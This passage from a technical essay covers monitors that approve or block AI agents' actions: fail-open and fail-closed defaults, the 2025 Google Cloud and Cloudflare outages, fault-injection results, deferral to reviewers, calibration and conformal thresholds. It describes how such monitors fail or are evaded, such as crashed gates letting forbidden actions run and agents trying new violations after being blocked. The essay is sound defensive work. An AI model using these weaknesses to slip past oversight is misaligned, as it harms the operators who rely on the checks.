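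With any fixed default, anyone who can make the monitor fail can force the default outcome. In 2012, Google largely dropped live revocation checks from Chrome and began sending the browser a list of important revoked certificates instead. Firefox later adopted a compressed list that covers far more of them. A browser with a local list doesn't need an immediate answer from the certificate authority, so it rarely has to fall back on a default, but the list may be some hours old. An action monitor could make the same tradeoff by keeping a local copy of the policy or of the record of who owns each branch.

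### Two outages caused by checks

Two large outages in 2025 show what can happen when a check fails and takes the service behind it down too.

On June 12, 2025, many Google Cloud services returned errors around the world. In its incident report, Google traced the failure to Service Control, the program that checks each request to Google's interfaces against policies and quotas. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new kind of quota check. The new code did not handle errors properly, and no test during its gradual release had run it, because it required a certain kind of policy. On June 12 somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region that read it.

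Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and switched off the faulty check within forty. Most regions then recovered, but in the large us-central1 region so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Recovery there took up to two hours and forty minutes.

In its report, Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. Google also promised to put new code in critical programs behind switches that are off by default, and to spread out restarts.

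Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Its bot-management module scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The module reads the inputs to its scoring model, called features, from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes. After a change to database permissions, the query that builds the file returned duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size. The module normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors saw error pages instead of websites.

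Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Real scores run from 1 to 99, with low numbers for traffic that is probably automated, and zero means the module did not compute a score. Customers whose rules blocked low scores therefore turned away real visitors. Those rules treated the missing score as a low one, so a fail-open setting for missing verdicts would not have helped.

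In its first report, Cloudflare promised to add more switches for disabling features quickly and to review how each module handles errors. After another outage on December 5, the company said it would also replace the logic that drops requests when a configuration file is corrupt. Its software would instead log the error and then either return to a known good state or pass the traffic without a score. Cloudflare also said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

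These are the companies' stated plans, and there are good reasons to let the checks concerned fail open. If a quota check is missing for an hour, some customers may use more than their share. If bot scores are missing, some unwanted programs get through. Either usually does less harm than making the whole service unavailable. The case for failing open is much weaker when a check guards an irreversible deletion or a large payment.

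The outages also show that failures can be strongly correlated, since one bad file broke machines everywhere at once. An organisation that sends the same policy to all its action monitors runs the same risk. If a faulty policy crashes them all, failing closed stops every agent at once, and failing open leaves every agent unsupervised. Releasing a policy to a few monitors first limits the damage under either default.

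### A test of both defaults in an agent system

Shaw's fault-injection study measured both defaults in Oathpost, a system Shaw built for AI agents. Its decision point writes each decision to a permanent record before sending the answer. If it cannot write the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

When no decision arrives, the client library follows the fail mode set for the agent's role. In "closed" mode, it refuses the call. In "open with alert" mode, it first saves a note called a gap marker to disk for a later audit to find, and then lets the call proceed.

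The system's default is "open with alert". *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026), a companion study of the same system, reports that this default applies even to roles whose policy is supposed to be enforced. An organisation could therefore turn on enforcement of a strict policy, see the system deny forbidden calls every day, and still have every call run when the decision point fails. The fail-closed results below come from roles that Shaw had set to closed.

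In each run, Shaw sent the decision point 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Faults began after 20 seconds, and most lasted until the 40-second mark. The 13 kinds of fault included a crashed database, a frozen policy engine, a broken network connection and a full disk. Shaw tested each kind five times and added five runs with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Clients received a decision for 125,112 requests, an error for 29,166 and no answer for 1,668.

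Every decision that a client received was in the record exactly once. To show that the test could detect a loss, Shaw also ran a weakened version that answered before the database had safely stored the decision. Crashing the database then erased seven decisions over five runs. The record's built-in check for tampering still passed every time, because the missing entries were the newest and their loss only made the record shorter.

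A smaller test measured whether actions ran, rather than what was recorded. Shaw made 17,810 calls through the client library and crashed the database, the decision point or the in-memory store in some of the runs. No call by the fail-closed role ran without a recorded permission, but 364 calls were refused. These were probably false blocks, because all 3,000 of that role's calls in fault-free runs went through. Every call by the fail-open role ran, and 168 left a gap marker. For 65 of those, the decision point had also recorded a decision, but too late for the client to use it. An auditor who added up checked and unchecked calls would count those 65 twice.

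The results provide less evidence about forbidden actions. In the main test, the fail-closed role made only calls that its policy allowed, so Shaw did not test whether a firm deny survives a fault. Shaw also built both the system and the test, and each fault occurred alone. Five repetitions of a fault with no lost decisions don't rule out a loss.

#### How slowness turns into blocking

Writing the record first also limits speed because each customer's decisions must be recorded one at a time. At low load, writing the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions, while 99 percent of answers arrived within half a second. When the system was saturated, four customers with separate records together completed about three times as many decisions as one customer.

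Under a fail-closed default, a slow monitor can do as much damage as a crashed one. When Shaw delayed traffic to and from the database by 50 milliseconds in each direction, the decision point delivered about one decision a second while clients sent 30 requests a second. Of the 1,415 requests from the fail-closed role during those faults, 173 received a decision. An organisation that chooses to fail closed therefore needs spare capacity and should keep the decision point close to its database.

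#### Answers based on missing data

Sometimes the decision point can still decide after losing part of its information. Oathpost keeps counts of recent calls in an in-memory store and uses them for rules such as "at most three calls a minute". If that store fails, the decision point refuses requests from enforced roles set to fail closed. For all other roles, it treats the counts as zero, marks the affected rules as not evaluated, and decides using the rest of the policy.

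In the runs where the store crashed, the decision point answered 79 of 1,382 requests from the fail-closed role during the fault, compared with 1,129 of 1,442 from the fail-open role. But most of these partial decisions came after the client's two-second deadline, when the client would already have run the call and saved a gap marker. A team that leaves an enforced role on the shipped default would lose its rate limits during such a fault, and for most calls the rest of the policy would not apply either.

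The fail mode also applies without an outage, such as when Oathpost's two policy engines disagree. In the companion study, Shaw made small deliberate changes to the engines' code to imitate programming mistakes. The engines disagreed on at least one test case for 66 percent of the altered versions that loaded. A bug of that kind would repeatedly trigger the default for the same sort of request.

### Agent gates that fail open on purpose

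Some designers make the monitor fail open so that it doesn't introduce errors of its own. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added small checking programs, called gates, to an agent that handles airline bookings in a benchmark. Before the agent cancels a reservation, for instance, a gate reads the booking database and checks whether the fare rules allow it. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the action go ahead. They say they did this to avoid false blocks caused by faults in the gates.

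This is a reasonable concern for gates of this kind. They make no calls to a language model and only read data that the agent can read too, so a crash is likely to come from a bug in the gate's code, and such a bug tends to recur. If a gate crashes whenever a booking has no middle name on file, failing closed would block every cancellation for those passengers, even on retry, until somebody fixed the code.

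But the same bug leaves a predictable set of bookings unchecked, and the tools in this benchmark carry out any correctly formatted request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that 78 percent of the failures they observed with an inexpensive model left wrong data in the system without causing an error message. When a gate crashes, a forbidden cancellation can go through with only an entry in the error log.

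They contrast this with a set of retail tools that check their own conditions. A cancellation tool, for example, returns an error unless the order is still pending. Failing open does little harm here, because the tool would block the forbidden action anyway. Before choosing a default, a designer should therefore find out what would stop a bad action without the monitor. For `billing-test`, that might be a setting on the project server that protects certain branches from deletion.

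Failing open also doesn't prevent false blocks by a working gate. One of the four gates was right in only 5 percent of its rejections. A gate with a badly written rule still returns a firm verdict, so the fail-open or fail-closed default never applies.

### Between running everything and blocking everything

An organisation can set different defaults for different actions. Intermediate designs let some work continue during a failure and hold back the actions that could do the most harm.

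#### A default for each type of action

The simplest refinement is to set the default by type of action. Shaw describes Tracekit, an auditing system for agents that gives each class of tool its own fail mode. If Tracekit can't reach the component that signs its records, it blocks fail-closed tools. It lets fail-open tools run and later adds a signed record of the gap. A coding agent could keep running tests this way during an outage, while its deletions and payments wait.

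Shaw cites two draft internet standards for agent records. One requires a record before any high-risk action. Under the other, hooks that only observe an agent should generally fail open, which makes sense because a hook that never blocks anything in normal operation should not start blocking when it breaks.

The classification has to work without the decision point. An enforcement point that relies on a language model to identify dangerous commands can't classify them while the model is unavailable. A fixed list of tool names is more dependable but cruder. The same shell tool can run harmless tests or delete a branch, so an organisation has to put the whole tool in the fail-closed class or give the agent separate, narrower tools.

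#### Read-only operation

Read-only operation is a two-class version of this design in which the agent may look at things but not change them. In Kubernetes, for example, admission checks never apply to requests that only read data, so an operator can still inspect a cluster while a failed webhook is blocking changes. Claude Code is similar in that its read-only actions mostly bypass the classifier.

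An agent in read-only mode can keep gathering information, such as who created `billing-test`, and have a better-prepared request ready when the monitor recovers. But reading can cause harm. If the agent opens a file of passwords, the contents may end up in its conversation history or in a later message. A read-only mode should therefore exclude confidential data, or at least prevent the agent from sending anything out.

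#### Reusing the last decision

An enforcement point can also store recent verdicts and reuse one when the decision point doesn't answer. Kubernetes can store answers from an outside authorisation service, by default for up to five minutes for permissions and 30 seconds for refusals. It also uses stored answers in normal operation, mainly to save time. But a stored permission can keep working for several minutes after somebody has withdrawn it.

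Reusing an earlier approval is safest when the new request matches the old one in every respect relevant to the policy. Yesterday's permission to delete the branch `old-logo` does not cover `billing-test`. Even an identical command can have a different effect later, for example if a colleague has since added work to the branch. A stored permission to read a particular folder should usually be safer to reuse than a stored permission to delete something, and one-time approvals should not be reusable.

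Storing the last working policy differs from storing verdicts. If a new policy file is corrupt, the decision point can keep using the previous version and still evaluate each new request. Cloudflare's plan to return to a known good state follows this approach. Keeping the old policy would help with a bad policy file but not with a crashed decision point, and the old policy would lack any prohibitions added since.

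#### Emergency override

The last option is to fail closed but let an authorised person force an action through. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't enter through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. The pictured door has an alarm, so nobody can use it unnoticed. Hospitals use a similar procedure, often called "breaking the glass", which lets doctors open the records of patients who are not normally theirs. United States health-privacy rules require a procedure for accessing patient data in an emergency.

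If the monitor is down when an agent needs to delete a corrupted file to bring a customer's website back, an override might let an engineer on duty enter a reason and authorise that one deletion for the next ten minutes. The system would save the engineer's name, the reason and the exact command before running the deletion, and somebody else would review the entry the next day. The agent must not be able to invoke the override itself, because that would amount to failing open.

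With XACML's obligations, a policy can make the record compulsory by permitting the emergency action only if the enforcement point writes an audit entry. A base or deny-biased enforcement point must then refuse the action if it can't write the entry, but a permit-biased one would allow it anyway.

An override has to keep working when the rest of the system fails. During Cloudflare's November outage, many customers could not log in to its control panel to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Engineers should be able to reach an action monitor's override without relying on the decision point, its database or the agent platform.

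Later review can identify and discourage misuse, but it can't restore a branch that existed nowhere else. Taking a backup before a forced deletion would reduce that risk. It would also help to track how often engineers use the emergency override. If they use it every day, reviewers will struggle to spot the cases that matter, and the monitor is probably blocking too much ordinary work.

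## When the odds and costs favour abstaining

Fail-open and fail-closed defaults apply when a monitor gives no answer. A monitor can also be running normally but be unable to determine whether the user may delete `billing-test`. It can guess, by returning permit or deny, or abstain, by returning undecided. Abstaining helps only if something better than a guess follows. The simplest case to analyse is escalation to a human reviewer, who takes time to decide and may make a mistake.

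### Chow's reject rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for pattern-recognition programs that may decline to classify an item. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the program declines if the expected loss from its best available answer exceeds a fixed loss for declining, and otherwise it answers. Declining is usually called "reject", which for an action monitor corresponds to "undecided", not "deny".

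*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. Every wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, and declining incurs a loss of *c*. If *p* is the probability that the item belongs to the first class, the program declines whenever *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. The answer is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly near the thresholds. If *c* is above 0.5, the program should always answer, because guessing at random loses only 0.5 on average.

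### What asking costs an action monitor

An action monitor needs a slightly more general rule because running a forbidden action usually does far more harm than blocking a permitted one, and the reviewer can be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies a nearly identical rule to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In its main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. With a perfect reviewer, the system should send a "safe" prediction for review if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 percent, and a "too warm" prediction if that chance exceeds 33.3 percent.

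The rule for a monitor needs six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the action is forbidden.
- *L* is the loss if a forbidden action runs.
- *B* is the loss from a false block.
- *H* is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay.
- *m* is the share of forbidden actions that the reviewer approves.
- *f* is the share of permitted actions that the reviewer turns down.

On average, allowing the action costs *pL* and denying it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The expected cost of asking is *H* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB*, where *H* applies every time and the other two terms cover the reviewer's missed violations and false blocks, respectively.

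Asking is cheaper than allowing when *H* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fB* is less than *pL*. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the lower limit:

*p* > (*H* + *fB*) / ((1 − *m*)*L* + *fB*)

Asking is cheaper than denying when the same sum is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives the upper limit:

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*B* − *H*) / ((1 − *f*)*B* + *mL*)

The monitor should return undecided and escalate when *p* is between these limits, permit the action when *p* is below them, and deny it when *p* is above them. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, escalating is never the best choice, and the monitor should permit the action when *p* is below *B* / (*L* + *B*) and deny it otherwise.

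Suppose that deleting a colleague's only copy of `billing-test` would cost 1,000, wrongly blocking the deletion would cost 10, and asking would cost 1. These figures are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. With a perfect reviewer, *m* and *f* are both zero, and asking has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 0.001 and 0.9. The monitor should allow the deletion without asking only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the deletion is permitted.

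Now suppose the reviewer approves 86.4 percent of forbidden actions, as in the study described in the section on human escalation, and rejects 3 percent of permitted ones. The range shrinks to about 0.0095 to 0.0100. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

| Probability that the deletion is forbidden | Allow | Deny | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask the unreliable reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
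| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.005 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.05 | 50.0 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 44.5 |
| 0.95 | 950.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 821.8 |

At a probability of 0.05, asking the unreliable reviewer has more than four times the expected loss of denying the deletion. Even in the narrow range where asking this reviewer has the lowest expected loss, it improves on guessing by at most about 0.05.

The expected loss from guessing is greatest when it is the same for allowing and denying. At that point it is *LB* / (*L* + *B*), which is 9.9 in the example. Asking a reviewer can be worthwhile only if *H* is less than (1 − *m* − *f*) times that amount. The factor 1 − *m* − *f* measures how well the reviewer distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who approves both equally often. For the unreliable reviewer it is 0.106, so asking is not worthwhile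 if *H* is more than about 1.05.

The limits also depend on how much harm an action can do. If the project server keeps a backup and restoring the branch would cost only 20, a perfect reviewer is worth asking only when *p* exceeds 0.05. A deletion with a 1 percent chance of being forbidden should then run without review, whereas without the backup it should go to the reviewer. Making actions reversible therefore reduces the number of questions for the reviewer as well as the damage.

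#### A test on coding-agent actions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied unequal penalties to a guard's errors on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The guard could only allow or escalate each action. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The penalty was 50 for running an action that deserved a block, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe action.

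With Claude Haiku as the scoring model, escalating everything had the lowest cost. Stopping every dangerous action meant escalating nearly every safe one too. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, could safely allow only a small share. Turan chose mostly ambiguous or disguised actions, so ordinary work should need fewer escalations. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme cost ratio would also change the result.

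In the same experiment, Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. If a policy doesn't cover an action, *p* can only be the chance that whoever has authority over the matter would forbid it, so an organisation needs to decide who that is before it collects examples for estimating *p*.

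### Learning which cases to pass on

The rates *m* and *f* are averages, so a reviewer may recognise a colleague's branch at once but overlook a dangerous option in a long shell command. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to hand a case to a human when the human is likely to do better than the machine. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 did the founding work, in which they trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. The training data must include the human's answers as well as the correct ones.

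Yu and colleagues prove that deferral raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the system passes on. This condition can be hard to meet, since their river model was right on about 93 percent of the days that their system sent for review. In a simulation, a reviewer with 90 percent accuracy lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent, while one with 95 percent accuracy raised it to 93.6 percent. Even when review lowers accuracy, it can still reduce costs if it prevents the expensive mistakes.

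Learning to defer relies on assumptions that may not hold where an agent is deployed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists several: the training examples contain the experts' answers, the mix of cases stays the same, and the experts neither change their behaviour nor become unavailable. A deferral rule fitted to one engineer's strengths may be wrong for the engineer who takes over the shift.

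*To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses systems that keep learning while in use but get a human answer only for the cases they defer. If such a monitor wrongly learns to allow a certain command, it stops receiving the answers that would correct the mistake. When staff are limited, the cost of asking also varies with the workload. In the branch example, even a perfect reviewer is not worth asking once a long queue raises *H* above 9.9.

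Yu and colleagues show that when there is time for only a fixed number of reviews, the system should choose the cases in which review saves the most expected cost. These are not necessarily the cases whose probability of being forbidden is closest to one half. Asking a perfect reviewer about a deletion with a 5 percent chance of being forbidden saves 8.5 in expected cost compared with denying it, while at 50 percent it saves only 4.

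### Error rates and coverage

Many organisations would struggle to quantify the harm of a deleted branch. They can instead set a limit on errors using selective prediction, in which a predictor answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the average loss on those cases. If every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate among the answers.

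Moving the threshold for abstaining trades risk against coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage, and the risk usually rises as the system answers more doubtful cases. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

Franc and colleagues compare three goals: minimising total loss, including a penalty for abstaining; maximising coverage under a limit on risk; and minimising risk with a required level of coverage. They prove that the best strategy has the same form for all three: the system gives its best answer when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose between the two at random when it is exactly at the threshold. An organisation that sets an error limit has therefore accepted some penalty for abstaining, even if nobody has calculated it.

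#### Why an error rate needs a minimum coverage

A monitor can achieve a low error rate by answering very little. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a system to abandon a language model's attempt at a mathematics problem when the estimated chance of success fell below the value of a fallback. On a set of olympiad problems, the model alone was right 43 percent of the time. With the system in place, it abstained on 90 percent of the problems and was right on 91 percent of the rest. The next-best method reached 75 percent at the same abstention rate, so the system was good at selecting which attempts to abandon. Even so, a monitor that abstained this often would send nine out of ten actions to somebody else.

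A system can meet some error limits by never answering. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studied systems that either label security alerts by type of attack or leave them to an analyst. A common guarantee limits the share of all alerts that the system labels wrongly. That share equals the share of alerts it labels (the action rate) multiplied by the error rate among those labels. A system that labels nothing therefore meets any such limit, and a system that labels 5 percent of alerts and gets them all wrong still meets a 5 percent limit. In one training run, a classifier that Li tested met its target without labelling any alerts, although this did not happen again when Li retrained it.

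Li proposes adding a minimum action rate. Suppose wrong labels may make up at most 5 percent of all alerts, and the system must label at least half of all alerts. Then at most 10 percent of its labels can be wrong, and it must label at least 45 percent of all alerts correctly. The equivalent for an action monitor is to report coverage next to every error rate, preferably counting missed violations and false blocks separately.

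#### Why coverage alone does not help either

A monitor also has to abstain on the right cases. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4 percent of a set of mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve. But only 79 percent of its choices were right, and attempting every problem would have been the right choice 81.8 percent of the time. A version trained with a different method made the right choice on 87.8 percent of problems. A later section describes a monitor whose abstentions were no better than random.

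Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a monitor's confidence predicts its mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, in which the agent gives a verdict and states its confidence. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, and the second only 29.6 percent. The second system's confidence was evidently a better guide to its mistakes. An organisation choosing a monitor should therefore compare risk-coverage curves as well as accuracy.

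### CorrectGuard

The most direct evidence on how many verdicts a safety monitor could give without help comes from *CorrectGuard*, an October 2026 Microsoft study by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman. They examined guardrails, models that check text for harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety rules, and hidden instructions. They assumed that nobody could inspect users' messages to find out whether the guardrail had judged them correctly.

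CorrectGuard is a second model that estimates the probability that the guardrail's decision is right. It receives the text and the decision but not the guardrail's internal workings. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system accepts the decision. Otherwise it abstains, and a stronger model could make the decision instead.

Faulkner and colleagues used 13 public datasets and three guardrails that anyone can download. They trained CorrectGuard on 12 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every dataset. This imitates real use, where messages differ from the training examples. The guardrails themselves were right only 58 to 69 percent of the time, averaged over the datasets, and missed roughly half of the harmful texts.

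With an error rate of no more than 10 percent, the best version for each guardrail could accept between 23.8 and 36.1 percent of its decisions. At 15 percent, it could accept between 37.5 and 52 percent. The ranking was clearly useful, because accepting decisions at random would have left the error rate unchanged, however few were accepted. But at the 10 percent limit, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the decisions still needed another check.

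A version designed for stronger privacy, which received only a scrambled fingerprint of each message, did much worse. At 10 percent risk, it could accept 14.4 percent of decisions from one guardrail and less than 2 percent from each of the other two. A monitor that withholds information from its second checker for privacy or security may lose coverage in a similar way.

These figures are probably optimistic for a new deployment, because Faulkner and colleagues read them off curves drawn from labelled test data. An organisation without labels would not know where to set the threshold for 10 percent risk. The guardrails also judged text, not proposed actions, so an action monitor's curve could be quite different.

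A 10 percent error rate can be far too high. If a tenth of the accepted permits in the branch example were wrong, each accepted permit would have an expected cost of 100, while denying the action would cost at most 10. CorrectGuard's error rate counts missed violations and false blocks equally, so it doesn't show what share of the errors each makes up.

### When the probability is wrong

CorrectGuard ranks decisions fairly well, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives predictions a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them turn out to be correct. In the study's best result, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise setting thresholds from measured risk-coverage curves instead of assuming the probabilities are accurate.

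The cost rule needs the actual probability. Suppose a monitor reports half the true value of *p* for every action. It still ranks the actions correctly, but an action with a true probability of 0.0015 appears to be below the limit of 0.001, so the monitor runs it when it should have asked. Larger errors do more harm. If the monitor reports 0.0005 for each deletion in a group where 2 percent are forbidden, the expected cost per deletion appears to be 0.5, but the real average is 20.

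*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) points out that Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, no single threshold can correct both. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave better accuracy at the same rejection rates on remote-sensing images of farmland. However, the thresholds were chosen using the test images, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit. A monitor could similarly set separate limits for permit and deny.

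Yu and colleagues show how much calibration can matter. For their main river model, whose probabilities were reasonably good, Chow's rule had a cost of 0.416 a day. With a deliberately overconfident model, the cost rose to 1.478. A separate estimator, trained on past errors to estimate the model's reliability, reduced that to 0.566. For the main model, however, using the estimator raised the cost from 0.416 to 0.567, even though it was slightly better at ranking errors. The rule required accurate estimates around a 1 percent chance of error, and the estimator had only 1,195 training examples.

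The branch example requires the monitor's probabilities to be accurate at around 0.1 percent, which is even harder to check. If an auditor examined 3,000 actions that the monitor considered safe and found none forbidden, the true rate of forbidden actions among them could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For rare and very damaging violations, few organisations will have enough labelled cases to confirm that the monitor's low probabilities are right.

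### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold without trusting the probabilities. It uses labelled examples to limit how often a certain error happens. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) gives a recipe for deciding when to let one model influence a robot's controller, and it carries over directly to an action monitor:

1. Collect *n* actions known to be forbidden, and have the monitor give each one a safety score, with higher scores for actions that look safer.
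2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The score at that position in the list is the threshold.
4. Let a new action run without review only if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 forbidden examples and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new forbidden action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it lands in one of the top five, so the chance of a miss is 5 percent. This holds however badly calibrated the scores are, although poor scoring makes the monitor stop more permitted actions.

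The calculation also requires at least 19 examples for a 5 percent limit and 999 for a 0.1 percent limit. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor lets nothing through. This minimum applies however good the agent is, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes for its own version of the method.

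#### Why the rare class needs its own threshold

Using only forbidden examples is essential, because a guarantee that holds across all actions can fail for the rare ones. If 1 percent of actions are forbidden, a monitor can be right 99 percent of the time and miss every violation. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested for this problem on 15 datasets with one rare class, including card fraud and truck failures. Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible labels for each case. With a single threshold, the sets met their overall target but in the worst case contained the correct label for under 1 percent of the rare class. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the share of rare cases whose set contained the correct label by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

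Separate thresholds also define when the monitor is undecided. If only one label, "permitted" or "forbidden", is plausible, the monitor returns that label. It is undecided if both are plausible, because the evidence does not separate them, or if neither is, because the action is unlike any of the examples. Singh and colleagues send both kinds of case to a human.

#### What the guarantee costs on agent tasks

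Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applied conformal calibration to 23 models that judged 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from a security benchmark for agents. With missed violations limited to 5 percent, the method made all 23 models block everything because it had too few malicious examples. It required 19, but Ray used half of the data for calibration at a time, which left about 17 or 18.

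With a risk limit of 10 percent, one of the models missed only 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate instructions. The guarantee held, but blocking that many legitimate instructions would make most agents useless. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore adds a second step, which favours thresholds with fewer abstentions and reviews among those that satisfy the risk limit.

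The limit for each action must also be much stricter than the limit for a whole task. Ray divides the acceptable risk by the number of steps. To keep the chance of any missed violation in a 20-step task below 5 percent, the monitor may miss at most 0.25 percent of violations at each step. Calibrating to that limit requires at least 399 examples of forbidden actions. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids this division but requires labels for those tasks.

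### When conditions change or the agent adapts

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. If the monitor rates next month's forbidden actions as safer than the calibration examples, more than 5 percent of them will get through. Steps within one task may not resemble each other, but *Conf-Guard* (2026), which stops conversations before they produce unsafe content, requires exchangeability only between whole conversations, not between their turns. It also calibrates on malicious conversations, so its guarantee limits the success rate of attacks that resemble them.

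*Black-Box Reliability Certification* says that updating the agent can break exchangeability, and it recommends calibrating again after each update. It also warns that the guarantee fails if someone, such as an attacker, chooses new cases after studying the calibration examples. If conditions have changed only slightly and the size of the change is known, giving more weight to the most relevant examples can correct the threshold.

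Chow's rule does not protect against such changes either. Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations, where it was wrong on 33.6 to 82.8 percent of days. Chow's rule sent only 8.2 to 35.6 percent of days for review, because the model's confidence stayed high. A separate check that compared the new measurements with the training data sent every day at every station to a reviewer. That was safe but saved no work, so a new station would need its own calibration data.

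A system that reacts to its own uncertainty can break the guarantee even with no attacker and no change in its surroundings. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports this for a robot controller that made a new plan whenever an uncertainty score was high. The threshold was meant to be exceeded in 10 percent of cases. The measured rate was 15.6 percent when the controller planned on a fixed schedule, but rose to 33.3 percent when it reacted to the score, because it then took more measurements in the situations where it was uncertain.

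An action monitor creates the same problem when it blocks an agent, because the agent may then propose an action it otherwise would not have. Ray proves that recordings of an unmonitored agent are not enough to determine how well a monitor will work. Two agents can behave identically until the first block, then one stops while the other attempts a new violation.

Ray also found this effect when running an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a monitor. Attacks on 34 tasks succeeded only without the monitor, and attacks on 5 others succeeded only with it. For a second, more permissive monitor, the counts were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since an agent can behave differently on each run, and the second monitor's overall improvement was not statistically significant. An organisation should therefore measure missed violations and false blocks with the monitor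 running and the agent free to respond to it, and repeat the measurement whenever the monitor or the agent changes.

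## How industrial and vehicle safety systems handle doubt

Railway signals are designed to stop trains whenever a stretch of track can't be confirmed clear, rather than to estimate the probability that it is. This works because a stopped train is in a safe state, a condition that a system can enter and stay in without causing harm. Reactors, robots and driverless cars also have safe states, but these can be harder to reach or maintain, and some serious incidents began with a wrong assumption about what counts as safe.

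### Interlocks and the safe state

An interlock blocks a hazardous operation unless there is a signal that the required conditions are met. A microwave oven, for example, heats only while switches in the door frame detect that the door is closed. If a wire to one switch breaks, the oven stays off, because a broken circuit has the same effect as an open door.

Railways apply the same idea to sections of track. In a classic track circuit, a battery sends a weak current along one rail, through a relay, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the relay stays closed and the signal can show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay. The relay opens and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a cut wire also turns the signal red. The relay's state doesn't show whether the cause is a train or a fault, but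 stopping is the right response to both.

This protects against a missing signal but not against a false one. Before the 1988 rail crash near Clapham Junction in London, a technician left an old wire in place during rewiring. The wire touched a terminal and kept feeding current to a relay while a train occupied the track, so the signal behind that train did not turn red. Another train ran into the first, and 35 people died. An action monitor that wrongly returns a firm permit fails in the same way.

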